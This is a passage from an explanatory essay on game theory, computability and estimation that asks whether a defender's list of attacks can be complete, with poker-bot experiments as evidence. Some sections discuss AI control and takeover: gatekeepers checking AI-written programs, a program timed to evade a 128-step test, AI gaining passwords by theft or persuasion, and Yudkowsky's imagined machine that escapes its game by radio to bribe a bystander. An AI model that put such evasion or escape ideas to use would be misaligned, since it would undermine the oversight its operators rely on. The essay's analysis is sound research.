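By contrast, leaving out some of the defender's options makes the game look worse for the defender than it is. If a model omits options on both sides, its calculated value for the game may be too high or too low. Even then, the chosen defence's real guarantee is never higher than the calculated one, because unlisted attacks can only lower the guarantee.

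Unless the attacker's gain is always the defender's loss, a forecast of what a particular attacker will do can be too optimistic or too pessimistic. For example, a company may believe that a thief can only break into its depot, when the thief would rather strip copper wire from a disused shed. Losing the wire costs the company almost nothing, so it does better than its forecast. A guarantee instead covers the worst case over all possible attacks, which can't improve when somebody adds an attack to the list.

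### Players who see different games

The argument so far has taken the view of somebody who can see the whole table, whereas games with unawareness take the view of a player who cannot. *Unawareness* means not having an option in mind at all, as opposed to being unsure whether anyone will use it. Tada (2022), in *Unawareness of Actions and Myopic Discovery Process in Simultaneous-Move Games with Unawareness*, stresses that this differs from giving the option a probability of zero. A person must have considered an option to give it any probability, even zero.

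In the opening example of *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007), the first player can stop, in which case both players get 1, or pass the move to the second player. The second player then chooses between a move that gives the first and second players 0 and 2, respectively, and one that gives them 2 and 3. If both know all this, the first player passes, and they end up with 2 and 3. If the first player is unaware of the second player's better move, passing seems to lead to 0, so the first player stops and both get 1.

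A first player may know about the move but doubt whether the second player does. If p is the chance that the second player is unaware of the move, passing earns 2(1 − p) on average, which beats stopping when p is below 1/2. Ordinary probability is enough to handle this uncertainty, but a first player who is unaware of the move has no p to estimate.

Halpern and Rêgo model such situations as a collection of games. One is the real game, as an all-knowing outsider would describe it. Each of the others is a subjective game that some player, at some point in play, believes is the real one. A rule specifies which game each player believes in at each point. Players can also have beliefs about each other's beliefs, so a player may know about a move and think the opponent doesn't.

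A strategy in this setting is a separate plan for each game the player might come to believe in. In a *generalized Nash equilibrium*, each plan is a best response within its game, given what the others do there. Halpern and Rêgo proved that one always exists. Their proof replaces each player with several, one for each game that player might believe in. A lottery at the start picks which game they play, and each new player receives a payoff only if the lottery picks the game that player believes in. This is an ordinary game, so it has a Nash equilibrium, which can be translated back into a generalized Nash equilibrium of the original.

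Such an equilibrium does not protect the unaware player. Suppose the company plays its maximin strategy for the port and the depot, and the attacker, who sees the real game, sabotages the unlisted supplier. Each player is playing a best response in the game they believe in, so this is a generalized Nash equilibrium, but the company loses $5 million instead of the $2 million it calculated. The existence theorem shows that the players' plans can fit their own views of the game, but it does not limit the damage.

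Generalized Nash equilibrium also rules out rather few strategies. In *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, Rêgo and Halpern (2007) proved that a strategy in an ordinary game is rationalizable exactly when it is part of a generalized Nash equilibrium of some suitably built game with unawareness. Rationalizability is a weak standard, which a strategy meets if some reasonable beliefs about the other players would justify it. They also extended the theory to sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible play even at points that nobody expected to reach. Theorists are still extending standard results to these games, for example in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025).

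Rêgo and Halpern point out that a player in an ordinary game could write a computer program at the start that covers every situation and then leave it to play, but a player with unawareness can't, because the program would have no instructions for moves the player had not thought of. This is a practical difficulty for automated defences, since somebody has to write a new program once the player discovers such a move, if there is still time.

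Feinberg (2005), in *Games with Incomplete Awareness*, developed a parallel theory, which also covers players who don't know that some other player exists. Feinberg's later *Games with Unawareness* (2020) has an example in which both players know every move and one of them still comes to grief. Alice chooses a row and Bob a column, and Alice's payoff comes first:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
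| a1 | 0, 2 | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| a2 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| a3 | 1, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |

Alice thinks Bob doesn't know about a3. If Bob knew only the first two rows, he might well play b2 and hope for a1, which would give them 3 each. Alice therefore plans to play a3 and get 4. But Bob knows about a3, and he also knows that Alice thinks he doesn't. He plays b3, and Alice gets 0, her worst possible payoff. Playing a2 would have guaranteed her 2. In security terms, Alice is a defender who gives up a guaranteed outcome to rely on a defence she wrongly believes is secret.

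The better-informed side may also have a reason to keep quiet. *Games with Unawareness* gives another example, in which a baker is due to deliver to a café on Monday and the café owner notices roadworks that give the delivery only an even chance of arriving. If he says nothing, the baker tries to deliver, and he gets 2 or −2 with equal chances, for an average of 0. If he warns her, she can invoke a clause about unforeseen events and deliver on Tuesday at full price, which leaves him with −2. He therefore does better by staying silent, although a warning would raise the baker's average payoff from 0 to 3. An attacker who has found an unlisted attack is in much the same position, and has even less reason to warn the defender.

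### Placeholders for attacks nobody can describe

A sensible defender knows that the list may be incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a *virtual move*, a placeholder in a player's model for an opponent's move that the player believes exists but cannot describe. The player specifies what she thinks would follow the move, or assigns it a payoff if she has no idea. They compare this to a chess program that looks a certain number of moves ahead and then scores the position. Games with virtual moves also always have a generalized Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium takes the player's guesses as given. In Halpern and Rêgo's model, the opponent's supposed move may not exist, and if it does, what follows may be nothing like what the player imagined.

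Virtual moves can change what a defender should do. Take the defence from the four-column table that guarantees 5.33, and suppose the defender also has a safe option, such as taking the system offline, that pays 3 whatever happens. If the four attacks are the only ones, the normal defence is better. Now add a virtual move. Let q be the probability that the attacker uses some unknown attack, and let f be the defender's payoff if that happens under the normal defence. Counting the normal defence at its guaranteed 5.33 when no unknown attack comes, its average payoff is

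(1 − q) · 5.33 + q · f,

and the safe option is better when this is less than 3, which means when

q > 2.33 / (5.33 − f).

| Defender's payoff f from the unknown attack | Safe option is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 44% |
| −20 | 9.2% |
| −100 | 2.2% |
| −1,000 | 0.23% |

The calculation is useful because it shows what the decision depends on. A defender who is sure that no attack could cause a loss above 20 can tolerate a fair chance of surprise, while one who might lose 1,000 can tolerate hardly any, because the threshold is forty times lower. But the defender has to choose between those rows without knowing what the attack is, and has to guess q as well. Two careful people could make different guesses and reach opposite decisions, and the theory provides no way to tell which of them is right.

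A defender might try to avoid estimating q by treating the unknown attack as one more column and playing the maximin strategy. The defender then chooses the safe option whenever f is below 3, however unlikely the attack is. Since anyone can imagine an attack that bad, this defender would never put any system online.

The example also assumes that the safe option yields 3 even against the unknown attack. It isn't obvious how anyone could know this about an attack nobody can describe. Taking a computer offline protects it from attacks over the network, but not from an employee with a memory stick. Calling an option safe is a claim about every attack, listed or not, and that claim needs separate support.

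The same placeholder can make a player more cautious or more adventurous, depending on how he guesses the unknown move would affect him. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country which suspects its enemy has an unknown weapon may make peace overtures. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, describes the opposite case. A player can take a guaranteed payoff of 4 or enter a game in which the other player may have a move he doesn't know about. If he imagines that the unknown move is good for him, he gives up the 4 to find out. Schipper says that he has no theory of how players evaluate imagined outcomes and that the model takes these payoffs as given.

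### Learning about attacks by suffering them

The economist G. L. S. Shackle made a broader complaint in 1972, which Schipper quotes. Shackle argued that game theory assumes the players know everything that can happen, and so leaves out "surprise, the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". Schipper set out to show that games with unawareness can include surprise and describe how it changes the players' lists.

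In his first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do with it, and delegating looks better to her in both cases. The agent also has a third option that she hasn't thought of, and it is the best of the three for him. She delegates, he takes the third option, and he gets 10 while she gets 0.

According to Schipper, every solution concept that theorists had proposed for such games predicts this outcome, and the equilibrium concepts among them classify it as an equilibrium. He objects that an equilibrium should be able to last. Once the manager has seen the third option, she is playing a different game, and next time she does the job herself. He calls her original view of the game "self-destroying" because acting on it sensibly was enough to overturn it.

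Schipper therefore models a sequence of games, called a *discovery process*. The players play a game with unawareness, each adds to their own view whatever the play revealed, and they play the updated game. Players never forget a discovery, so their lists can only grow. Since the model contains finitely many possible games, this growth must eventually stop at a game in which further play reveals nothing new, called a *self-confirming game*. Schipper proved that the players can reach such a game using only strategies that reasonable beliefs would justify, and that it has a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which nobody discovers anything, each player's choices are best given their beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs.

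This partly answers Shackle. The theory can represent a surprise and what the victim learns from it, but it doesn't prevent the surprise. The manager discovers the agent's third option only by getting 0. That is acceptable for a defender who can absorb the loss and play again, as a bank absorbs a new type of card fraud and then blocks it. Suppose instead that the port-and-depot company has reserves of 12 million dollars and faces ten unlisted attacks, each costing 5 million the first time and nothing once the company knows about it. The process would settle down after at most ten surprises, but the company would be bankrupt after three. If a single attack causes a loss that nobody can undo, the defender has no later round in which to use what it learned.

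Even when the defender survives, the process can settle while the list is still incomplete. In Schipper's second example, each player has an action that the other doesn't know about. The second player would discover the first player's hidden action only by making a move that looks worse to him than another he has, so he never discovers it, and both players miss the outcome that would have been best for them. The game is still self-confirming. A defender who has gone years without a surprise may have a complete list, or may never have done what would reveal the missing attack.

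Schipper also assumes that players know their own payoff at the end of each game and understand the consequences of an action as soon as they discover it. He acknowledges that this is not always realistic, and gives the example of Röntgen, who didn't immediately realise that X-rays could do harm. Similarly, a company whose designs have been secretly copied may not notice any loss for years, and it won't discover the attack until then.

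Schipper also assumes that players are impatient, maximising their payoff in the current game without considering later ones, to exclude the effects of repeated play. A patient attacker would see that using an unlisted attack reveals it, and might save it for when it would do the most harm. In that case, the defender would learn little from the early rounds.

Schipper shows that the players' views settle but, as Tada points out, not that their behaviour converges to the equilibrium. Tada proves a convergence result for simpler players, who always respond to what their opponents did in the previous round. Their play ends up within a set of actions that is closed under rational behaviour, meaning nobody who expects the others to stay inside the set has a reason to leave it. Tada's players also have finite sets of actions.

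A theorem in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bears on how many rounds this might take. It covers computer programs that build a list of strategies by repeatedly choosing a mixture of those already listed and adding an exact best response to it. For a defender, this would be like having each round's attacker reveal the most damaging attack on the current defence. For any rule that chooses the mixture using only the payoffs among listed strategies, there is a game with N strategies in which the program either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy, which takes at least N − 1 rounds.

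Zhang and colleagues also proved that some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only S strategies, and that another rule finds an equilibrium within S + 2 rounds, so the delay doesn't come from the games being inherently hard. With 100 strategies and an equilibrium that uses three of them, the faster rule takes at most 5 rounds instead of at least 99. But it requires payoffs from the full game, including those of strategies not yet on the list. These games are worst cases built to defeat a particular rule, and a real defender might learn much faster, but a defender who works only from the attacks seen so far has no general guarantee of doing so.

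If N is finite, even the slowest learner eventually stops being surprised. Schipper's proof also needs a finite number of possible moves, so that a list that only grows must eventually stop growing. If an attacker can keep inventing attacks, the list can grow for ever, and the proof no longer shows that the surprises end.

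## Arguments over whether a list of attacks can be complete

The first argument against a complete list, in open settings such as a computer network or a company with staff and suppliers, is that there are too many possible attacks to check. An attack is usually a sequence of steps. If an attacker has 20 possible actions at each step, there are 20^10, or about 10 trillion, sequences of ten steps, and a computer that checked a million a second would need about four months to check them all. There are about 10^26 sequences of twenty steps, which would take the same computer more than 3 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about two more steps in the same time.

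The count alone doesn't prove that a list must be incomplete. Like the list of every keystroke sequence, "every sequence of up to twenty actions" is complete, but it doesn't identify which sequences do harm. Analysing the system may be a quicker way to find out than trying each sequence, but Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, limits what such analysis can determine.

### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every program, whether it has a particular behavioural property, such as revealing a password on some input. The theorem applies to any behavioural property that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contrasts such properties with a property of how a machine is written, whether its description has at most 100 states, which anyone can check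 by counting. Software testers face a similar limit. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues note in *Reachable Coverage* that nobody can decide in general whether any input will reach a given piece of code.

The proof relies on the halting problem, the question of whether a program ever stops. If some procedure could always answer it, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code, loops for ever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops for ever". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure can't exist. For any program M, a programmer can also write a new program that runs M internally and opens a safe once M stops. The new program opens the safe if and only if M stops, so a perfect test for safe-opening programs would solve the halting problem and therefore can't exist either.

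In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this construction to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper who decides from the code which ones may run. The gatekeeper can confirm that a program opens the safe by running it until it does, but no kind of finite evidence can identify every program that never opens it. For example, a program could check the even numbers from 4 upward and open the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote.

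Adding rules to a checker that never approves a harmful program can't make it approve every harmless one. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle builds a harmless program that it fails to approve. The program runs the checker on its own code and opens a safe, which counts as harm, only if the checker approves it. Approval would therefore make the program harmful, so the checker never approves it and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

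Real computers have finite memory, which removes the problem in principle. A program with m bits of memory must repeat one of its 2^m states within 2^m steps and then loop forever, so running it that long shows everything it will ever do, though 100 bits are enough to make this impractical. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is right about every program can't be much faster, in the worst case, than running the program for the whole time allowed. Such a checker also needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks, which puts a defender with less computing capacity than the attacker at a disadvantage.

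All these results concern arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes that developers should build AI systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify whatever system they have. Most programs are also easy to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs at random. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps exposed all of those. However, an attacker doesn't write programs at random, and one who knows about the 128-step test can write a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129.

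### Facts the defender does not know

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that the defender may also lack facts that the attacker has. In *Strong uncontainability*, someone from the tenth century tries to guess how people in the twentieth century will cool their houses. This person might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but wouldn't think of an air conditioner. Even an exact blueprint wouldn't help, because the machine relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody knew then.

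This goes further than the counting argument because it applies even to a defender who somehow listed every possible blueprint. The air conditioner would be on that list, but marked as useless. In a payoff table, the attack would have a column with the wrong numbers in it.

Yudkowsky doesn't think this happens in every domain. *Rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to a given intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. It has too many irregular strategies for that intelligence to find all the best ones, and its known workings don't make it easy to set absolute limits on what someone could achieve. Noughts and crosses meets neither condition. The board can be filled in at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders. Yudkowsky notes in *Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the explanatory essay website Arbital, that a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows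 the basic strategies.

The limit disappears if the player can act outside the game. In the same article, Yudkowsky imagines a machine that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. He therefore considers noughts and crosses in the real world richer than chess or Go played strictly by the rules. The bribe is far-fetched, but *Rich domain* mentions a real case in which an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, used transistors to form a radio as part of a clock circuit.

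Yudkowsky's main evidence that real domains are rich is historical. People in the tenth century could not have anticipated the twentieth, and he sees no reason to think the present generation is the first to know all the laws of nature. As evidence against richness, he cites well-understood sciences such as chemistry, where even an arbitrarily clever agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents.

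The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because people in the twentieth century had a thousand more years of experiments behind them, not greater innate intelligence. An AI attacker and a defender who read the same journals start from much the same facts, and the attacker's advantage is that it works out their implications faster. That advantage can still be large, since AI systems have found flaws that human experts missed.

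### Long plans in an unpredictable world

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman (2022) accept that AI systems may surpass people at hacking, software development and much of science, but doubt that superior intelligence helps much with long-term planning. Weather forecasters with better models far outperform simple rules over a few days, but their lead shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Barak and Edelman expect the same in running companies and countries. They cite Swedish army entrance examinations, in which the heads of large companies averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%.

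If they are right, the huge number of long sequences matters less, because most would fail. If each step of a plan works 90% of the time and the plan needs every step, a 20-step plan succeeds about 12% of the time and a 50-step plan about 0.5%. But this assumes that the attacker never retries a step or changes course. A commenter on the essay also objected that an AI needs to find only one long plan that gives it a significant advantage.

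A defender's bigger worry is that many serious attacks are short. Barak and Edelman class hacking as work for engineers rather than leaders, so it is among the tasks where they expect AI to be most useful. They also argue that people with AI tools could defend against hacking by producing far more software whose security they have formally verified, and that AI systems will be competing against people who have AI tools of their own. These tools narrow the gap between attacker and defender, but they don't ensure that the defender finds an attack first.

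### Knowing an attack and being able to carry it out

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question a different step in the argument by separating intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. An agent might know hundreds of unlisted attacks but lack the money, passwords or machinery to carry out any of them. A defender who withholds resources shrinks the set of feasible attacks (X in the model of Brown and colleagues) without needing to know how the attacker would have used those resources.

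Ways of gaining resources are attacks too, and the defender may not have listed them. An attacker with no password can steal one, or persuade an employee to lend one. People also willingly give an AI system power when they let it manage their email or payments.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect to foresee everything. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they recommend resilience, meaning policymaking that lets people adapt as AI changes. Like the players in Schipper's discovery process, a society that can recover from surprises has less need of a complete list, provided it survives them. *AI is not normal technology* objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so their early pace doesn't show that AI resembles earlier technologies. If the pace picks up, society will have less time to adapt between surprises.

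### Grouping attacks by what they touch

A defender can also argue that attacks don't need to be listed one by one. Infinitely many programs would open Pérez-Acle's safe, but all of them must perform the same operation. A monitor that blocks that operation stops all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Similarly, if stolen gold can leave a bank only through one door, the bank can stop robberies by guarding that door.

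The port-and-depot table groups attacks in this way. "Attack on the port" covers arriving by boat, arriving by lorry and walking in with forged papers, and the 0 in that column means a guard at the port stops all of them. If forged papers would fool the guard, the list of columns is still complete but the 0 is wrong. The entry for a group should be the worst loss any attack in it could cause, and the defender has to establish that without examining every attack.

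Checking for the harm itself, instead of listing attacks, works best when the harm is a definite event. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a behavioural category only if a finite record of what it has visibly done is enough to place it there. Such a record can show that a safe opened, but not that some customer will never get an answer. The defender must also check for the right event. If thieves want photographs of a bank's customer files, a guard who checks only for gold at the door won't stop them.

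Groups that are easy to check can also be too broad. Pérez-Acle tried the rule "reject anything that contains the forbidden operation" on every machine of a simple kind with three, four or five states. The rule admitted no harmful machines, but only 71.9% of the harmless machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

### Estimating what is missing from past cases

A defender who can't prove that a list is complete can try to estimate how incomplete it is. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method while working on the German navy's Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) introduces the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Somebody repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next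 ball has a new colour is

number of colours seen exactly once ÷ number of draws.

If a company has recorded 200 break-ins, and 10 types appear only once in the record, the chance that the next break-in is of a new type is about 10/200, or 5%.

To see why this works, take a type that has probability p on each draw. The chance that n draws all miss it and the next draw finds it is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n draws is n·p(1 − p)^(n−1), or p(1 − p)^(n−1) after dividing by n. The two expressions differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare types, and common types add very little to either once n is large. Summed over all types, the first gives the chance that the next draw is a new type, and the second gives the expected value of the estimate. Calculating the estimate doesn't require knowing how many types there are.

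Small records give unreliable estimates. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, three of which appeared once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20%. With four such meanings, it would have been 27%. For records of n cases, *NOVA* (2026) gives a standard error bound of order 1/√n. For 200 break-ins, that is about 7 percentage points, which is more than the 5% estimate. The estimate also doesn't measure the damage from a new type of break-in, which might be anything from a broken window to the loss of the whole depot.

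Software testing provides much larger records. A *fuzzer* is a program that feeds huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to another program to find faults. *STADS* (Böhme 2018) treats each path an input can take through the code as a type. After 12 hours of testing an image-processing program, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was below 1 in a million. Since an undiscovered crash would lie on a new path, the same figure is an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes the first crash. But Böhme notes that these claims cover only inputs the fuzzer can generate.

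### Why an attacker is unlike an urn

The usual estimators assume draws from an urn whose contents don't change, with each draw independent of the others. Even some fuzzers break these conditions, because they use what earlier inputs revealed to choose later ones. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the estimators then put the risk much too low. An engineer who relied on them might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than they indicate to reach the intended level of safety. *Just Wing It* (2024) reports earlier research showing that the Good-Turing estimate works only under restrictive conditions when each case in a sequence depends on the last.

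The estimate can also be too high. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth test enters a long, rarely used branch of a program, and the number of code elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by the 100 tests gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one such element. There are three, so the estimate becomes 3%.

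Attackers who choose their methods cause a worse problem, which better counting cannot fix. Suppose a company has recorded 1,000 break-ins and has seen every type at least twice. An estimate based on the number of types seen only once would put the chance that the next break-in is of a new type at zero. But if an attacker has just discovered a new way in and will use it next, the true chance is 100%. The company's own precautions also change which attacks occur, because blocking the common types pushes attackers towards others.

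Good-Turing is still useful for threats that don't adapt to the defender, such as scam emails sent to millions of addresses. Against a capable attacker, a high estimate is a good reason to think the list is incomplete, but a low one offers little reassurance.

### What makes a complete list possible

A list of attacks can be complete if the attacker has a fixed set of actions and nothing outside that set can affect the result. To use the list, the defender must be able to work through the actions or group them and limit the worst that each group can do. The domain must also stay as the defender described it, because a software update or a new supplier can add actions.

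| Domain | Can the defender list every action? | Can the defender work out or limit the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses, strictly by the rules | Yes | Yes, by checking every game |
| Chess, strictly by the rules | Yes | Not by checking every game |
| Arbitrary programs on a sealed computer | Yes, as instructions | Not by inspection, but a monitor can block a named operation |
| Turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents | Not one by one | Yes, from the laws of chemistry |
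| A company with staff, suppliers and a network | No | Only for harms that must pass a point the company controls |

Reasoning alone can show what follows if a system belongs in one of these rows, but finding out which row a particular system belongs in requires examining it. For example, to establish that a computer is sealed, someone has to check its wiring, its power supply and everyone who has a key to the room.

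## Experiments with game-playing programs

In a game, unlike in a real company, the rules fix every legal move, so a researcher can delete some of the opponent's moves from the defender's model, have the defender solve the reduced game, and then test the defender against an opponent who uses the deleted moves. If the game is small, a computer can calculate exactly how much worse the defender does because of the omission.

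### A short list in six-card poker

Waugh and colleagues ran this experiment on no-limit Leduc hold'em, a version of the six-card poker game in which they found that a longer list can make a defence worse. The deck has two kings, two queens and two jacks. Each player puts one chip in the pot, receives a private card and bets. The dealer then turns up a shared card, and the players bet again. If nobody folds, a player whose private card matches the shared card wins. If neither card matches, the higher private card wins. Each player starts with 12 chips and has 12 possible bet sizes, from a quarter of the pot to all their remaining chips ("all-in").

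When the opponent made a bet that wasn't on the defender's list, the defender treated it as one of the listed bets, which programmers call *translation*. A defender that had listed only the all-in bet therefore answered every bet as if the opponent had gone all-in. An opponent could bluff with a quarter of the pot and make the defender fold the same hands it would fold to an all-in bet. Translation also makes the defender miscalculate the size of the pot, which worsens its later decisions.

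Having a complete list of the opponent's bets protected the defender far more than having more bets of its own. A defender whose only bet was all-in, but which had the complete list, was exploitable for 5.7 thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is one chip. A defender with all twelve bets of its own, but only the opponent's all-in bet on its list, was exploitable for 247.7 thousandths, or about a quarter of a chip per hand.

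| Opponent's bets on the defender's list | Exploitability of a defender with all 12 bets of its own |
|---|---|
| All-in | 247.7 |
| Pot, all-in | 390.4 |
| Pot, twice the pot, all-in | 276.1 |
| Half the pot, pot, all-in | 193.7 |
| Half the pot, pot, twice the pot, all-in | 103.2 |
| All 12 | 0 |

Adding the pot-sized bet to the shortest list made the defender much worse off. With four bets listed, the defender was still about 18 times as exploitable as one that could only go all-in but had listed every bet.

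These figures depend partly on which of a model's tied solutions the computer happened to find. Waugh and colleagues measured this effect in a version of the game with fixed bet sizes, simplifying the cards instead of the bets. For one model, picking the best of the tied solutions cut exploitability from 345.7 to 232.9. The same lopsidedness appeared in this version. A player that could not see its own card until the shared card arrived, but modelled the opponent fully, was exploitable for 219.3. A player that saw its own card but assumed the opponent could not see theirs was exploitable for 459.5, and for 328.8 even with the best tied solution.

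### Unlisted bets in full-sized poker

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player poker game, has more than 10^160 decision points. The leading programs of 2016 solved a simplified version with few bet sizes and grouped hands, and used translation for everything else. Nobody could compute a best response in the full game, so researchers ranked the programs by playing them against each other.

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a way to attack poker programs that takes little computation. The attacker needs access to the program's strategy to look up what the program would do with any private hand. Of the 1,326 possible two-card hands, the attacker starts by treating all those that contain none of its own cards as equally likely. Each time the program acts, the attacker multiplies the probability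 of each hand by the chance that the program would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

When it is the attacker's turn, it considers each possible bet and assumes that nobody will bet again afterwards. Suppose there is no earlier bet to match. Let P be the pot, a the size of the bet, f the chance that the program folds, and w the attacker's chance of winning if the program doesn't fold. The bet is then worth

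f·P + (1 − f)·[w·(P + a) − (1 − w)·a].

For example, suppose the pot is 100 and the attacker is considering a bet of 100. If the program folds 60% of the time, and the attacker wins 30% of the time when it doesn't fold, the bet is worth 60 + 0.4 × (60 − 70) = 56. If the attacker's overall chance of having the better hand is 42%, declining to bet is worth 42, so the attacker bets. The attacker makes this comparison for every bet size it is considering and chooses the best option.

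Local best response gives only a lower bound on exploitability. The attacker plays legal poker, so it can't win more on average than the best possible opponent, but it may win much less because it looks only one action ahead. Lisý and Bowling showed this with a program that calls every bet whatever its cards. The best response waits until all the cards are out and then goes all-in with the better hands, winning about 50 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a compulsory opening bet). Local best response goes all-in as soon as it is the favourite and wins about 34. When they stopped it from betting in the first two rounds, it won 49.

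The clearest evidence in *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) on unlisted bets comes from a program that did not group its cards. To keep the problem manageable, its builders listed only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, and go all-in. *DeepStack* reports that the solution still took almost 2 terabytes of memory and about 14 years of processor time. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

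| Attacker | Attacker's average winnings |
|---|---|
| Full best response, listed bets only | 90 |
| Local best response, listed bets only | −536 |
| Local best response, smallest legal bet, 2, 4 and 8 times the pot, all-in | 1,849 |
| Local best response, 56 bet sizes | 2,403 |

The program was close to perfect against the bets on its list, but against bets outside the list it lost at least three times the 750 that a player loses by folding every hand. A few unfamiliar bet sizes, rather than all 56, were nearly enough to cause this loss. A less predictable form of translation, which chooses at random between the nearest listed bets, reduced the loss only to about 1,981.

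In the second row, local best response was restricted to listed bets and lost heavily to a program that a full best response could beat. A program may therefore still have flaws even if local best response doesn't beat it.

The programs that grouped cards gave a different result. Local best response won 4,743 per hand from the 2013 version of Hyperborean, a University of Alberta program, using only bets on that program's list, and 5,062 using 56 bet sizes. Against the 2014 version, it won 4,789 without the extra bets and 4,675 with them, a difference within the margin of error. Extra options can hurt an attacker that looks only one step ahead, because it may choose a bet that spoils a better opportunity later.

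Lisý and Bowling concluded that these programs were exploitable more because they grouped cards coarsely than because their lists of bets were short. The Hyperborean programs already lost so much to listed bets that unlisted ones hardly mattered. A longer list would therefore have helped them little until somebody improved how they evaluated their cards.

Competition results had not shown any of this. The three best programs of 2016 finished within 0.024 big blinds of one another, while the two that Lisý and Bowling tested could each be exploited for more than 3 big blinds.

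### Solving the game again after each bet

Instead of translating an unfamiliar bet into one it already knows, a program can add the bet to its model and solve the rest of the game again while the opponent waits. This is harder in poker than in chess, because the right play in one part of a poker game depends on what the opponent could have earned in other parts.

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin game to show why a player may not be able to find the best strategy for one part of a game by studying that part alone. Only the first player sees how the coin landed. She can sell it, which earns her 0.50 if it landed heads and −0.50 if it landed tails, or she can let the second player guess how it landed. If he guesses, she loses 1 if he is right and wins 1 if he is wrong. His best strategy is to guess heads a quarter of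 the time, so that letting him guess earns her the same on average as selling, whichever way the coin landed. If the two sale prices are swapped, he should guess heads three-quarters of the time, even though the payoffs for guessing are the same.

Brown and Sandholm's programs therefore use the original solution to estimate, for each hand the opponent might hold, what the opponent could have earned with the listed bets. They then solve the game that follows the unlisted bet, looking for a strategy that leaves the opponent no better off for having made it. If the estimates are wrong, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the original, so this version of the method isn't guaranteed to improve on it.

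The experiment used a reduced form of hold'em with three bet sizes: half the pot, three-quarters of the pot and the whole pot. The defender's list left out the three-quarters bet. With translation, the defender was exploitable for 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, even though the missing bet lay between two listed ones. With re-solving, the figure fell to between 119 and 150, depending on the variant of re-solving.

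In January 2017 the poker program Libratus beat four leading specialists by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands. It followed a precomputed strategy for the first two betting rounds. From the third round onwards it computed a new strategy during play, and did so again after every later bet by its opponent. Claudico, a program of the older kind, had lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

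DeepStack re-solves at every decision and never computes a strategy for the whole game. It keeps the probability of each hand it could hold, given how it has played, and an upper limit on what the opponent could expect to win with each possible hand. Neither record needs updating when the opponent bets, so DeepStack has no reason to match the bet to a listed one. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of the positions beyond. Moravčík and colleagues proved that its exploitability is below

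k₁·ε + k₂/√T,

where ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of rounds of calculation, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. But the proof assumes that DeepStack considers every legal action when it looks ahead. To play at a normal speed, it considers folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, and Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the guarantee.

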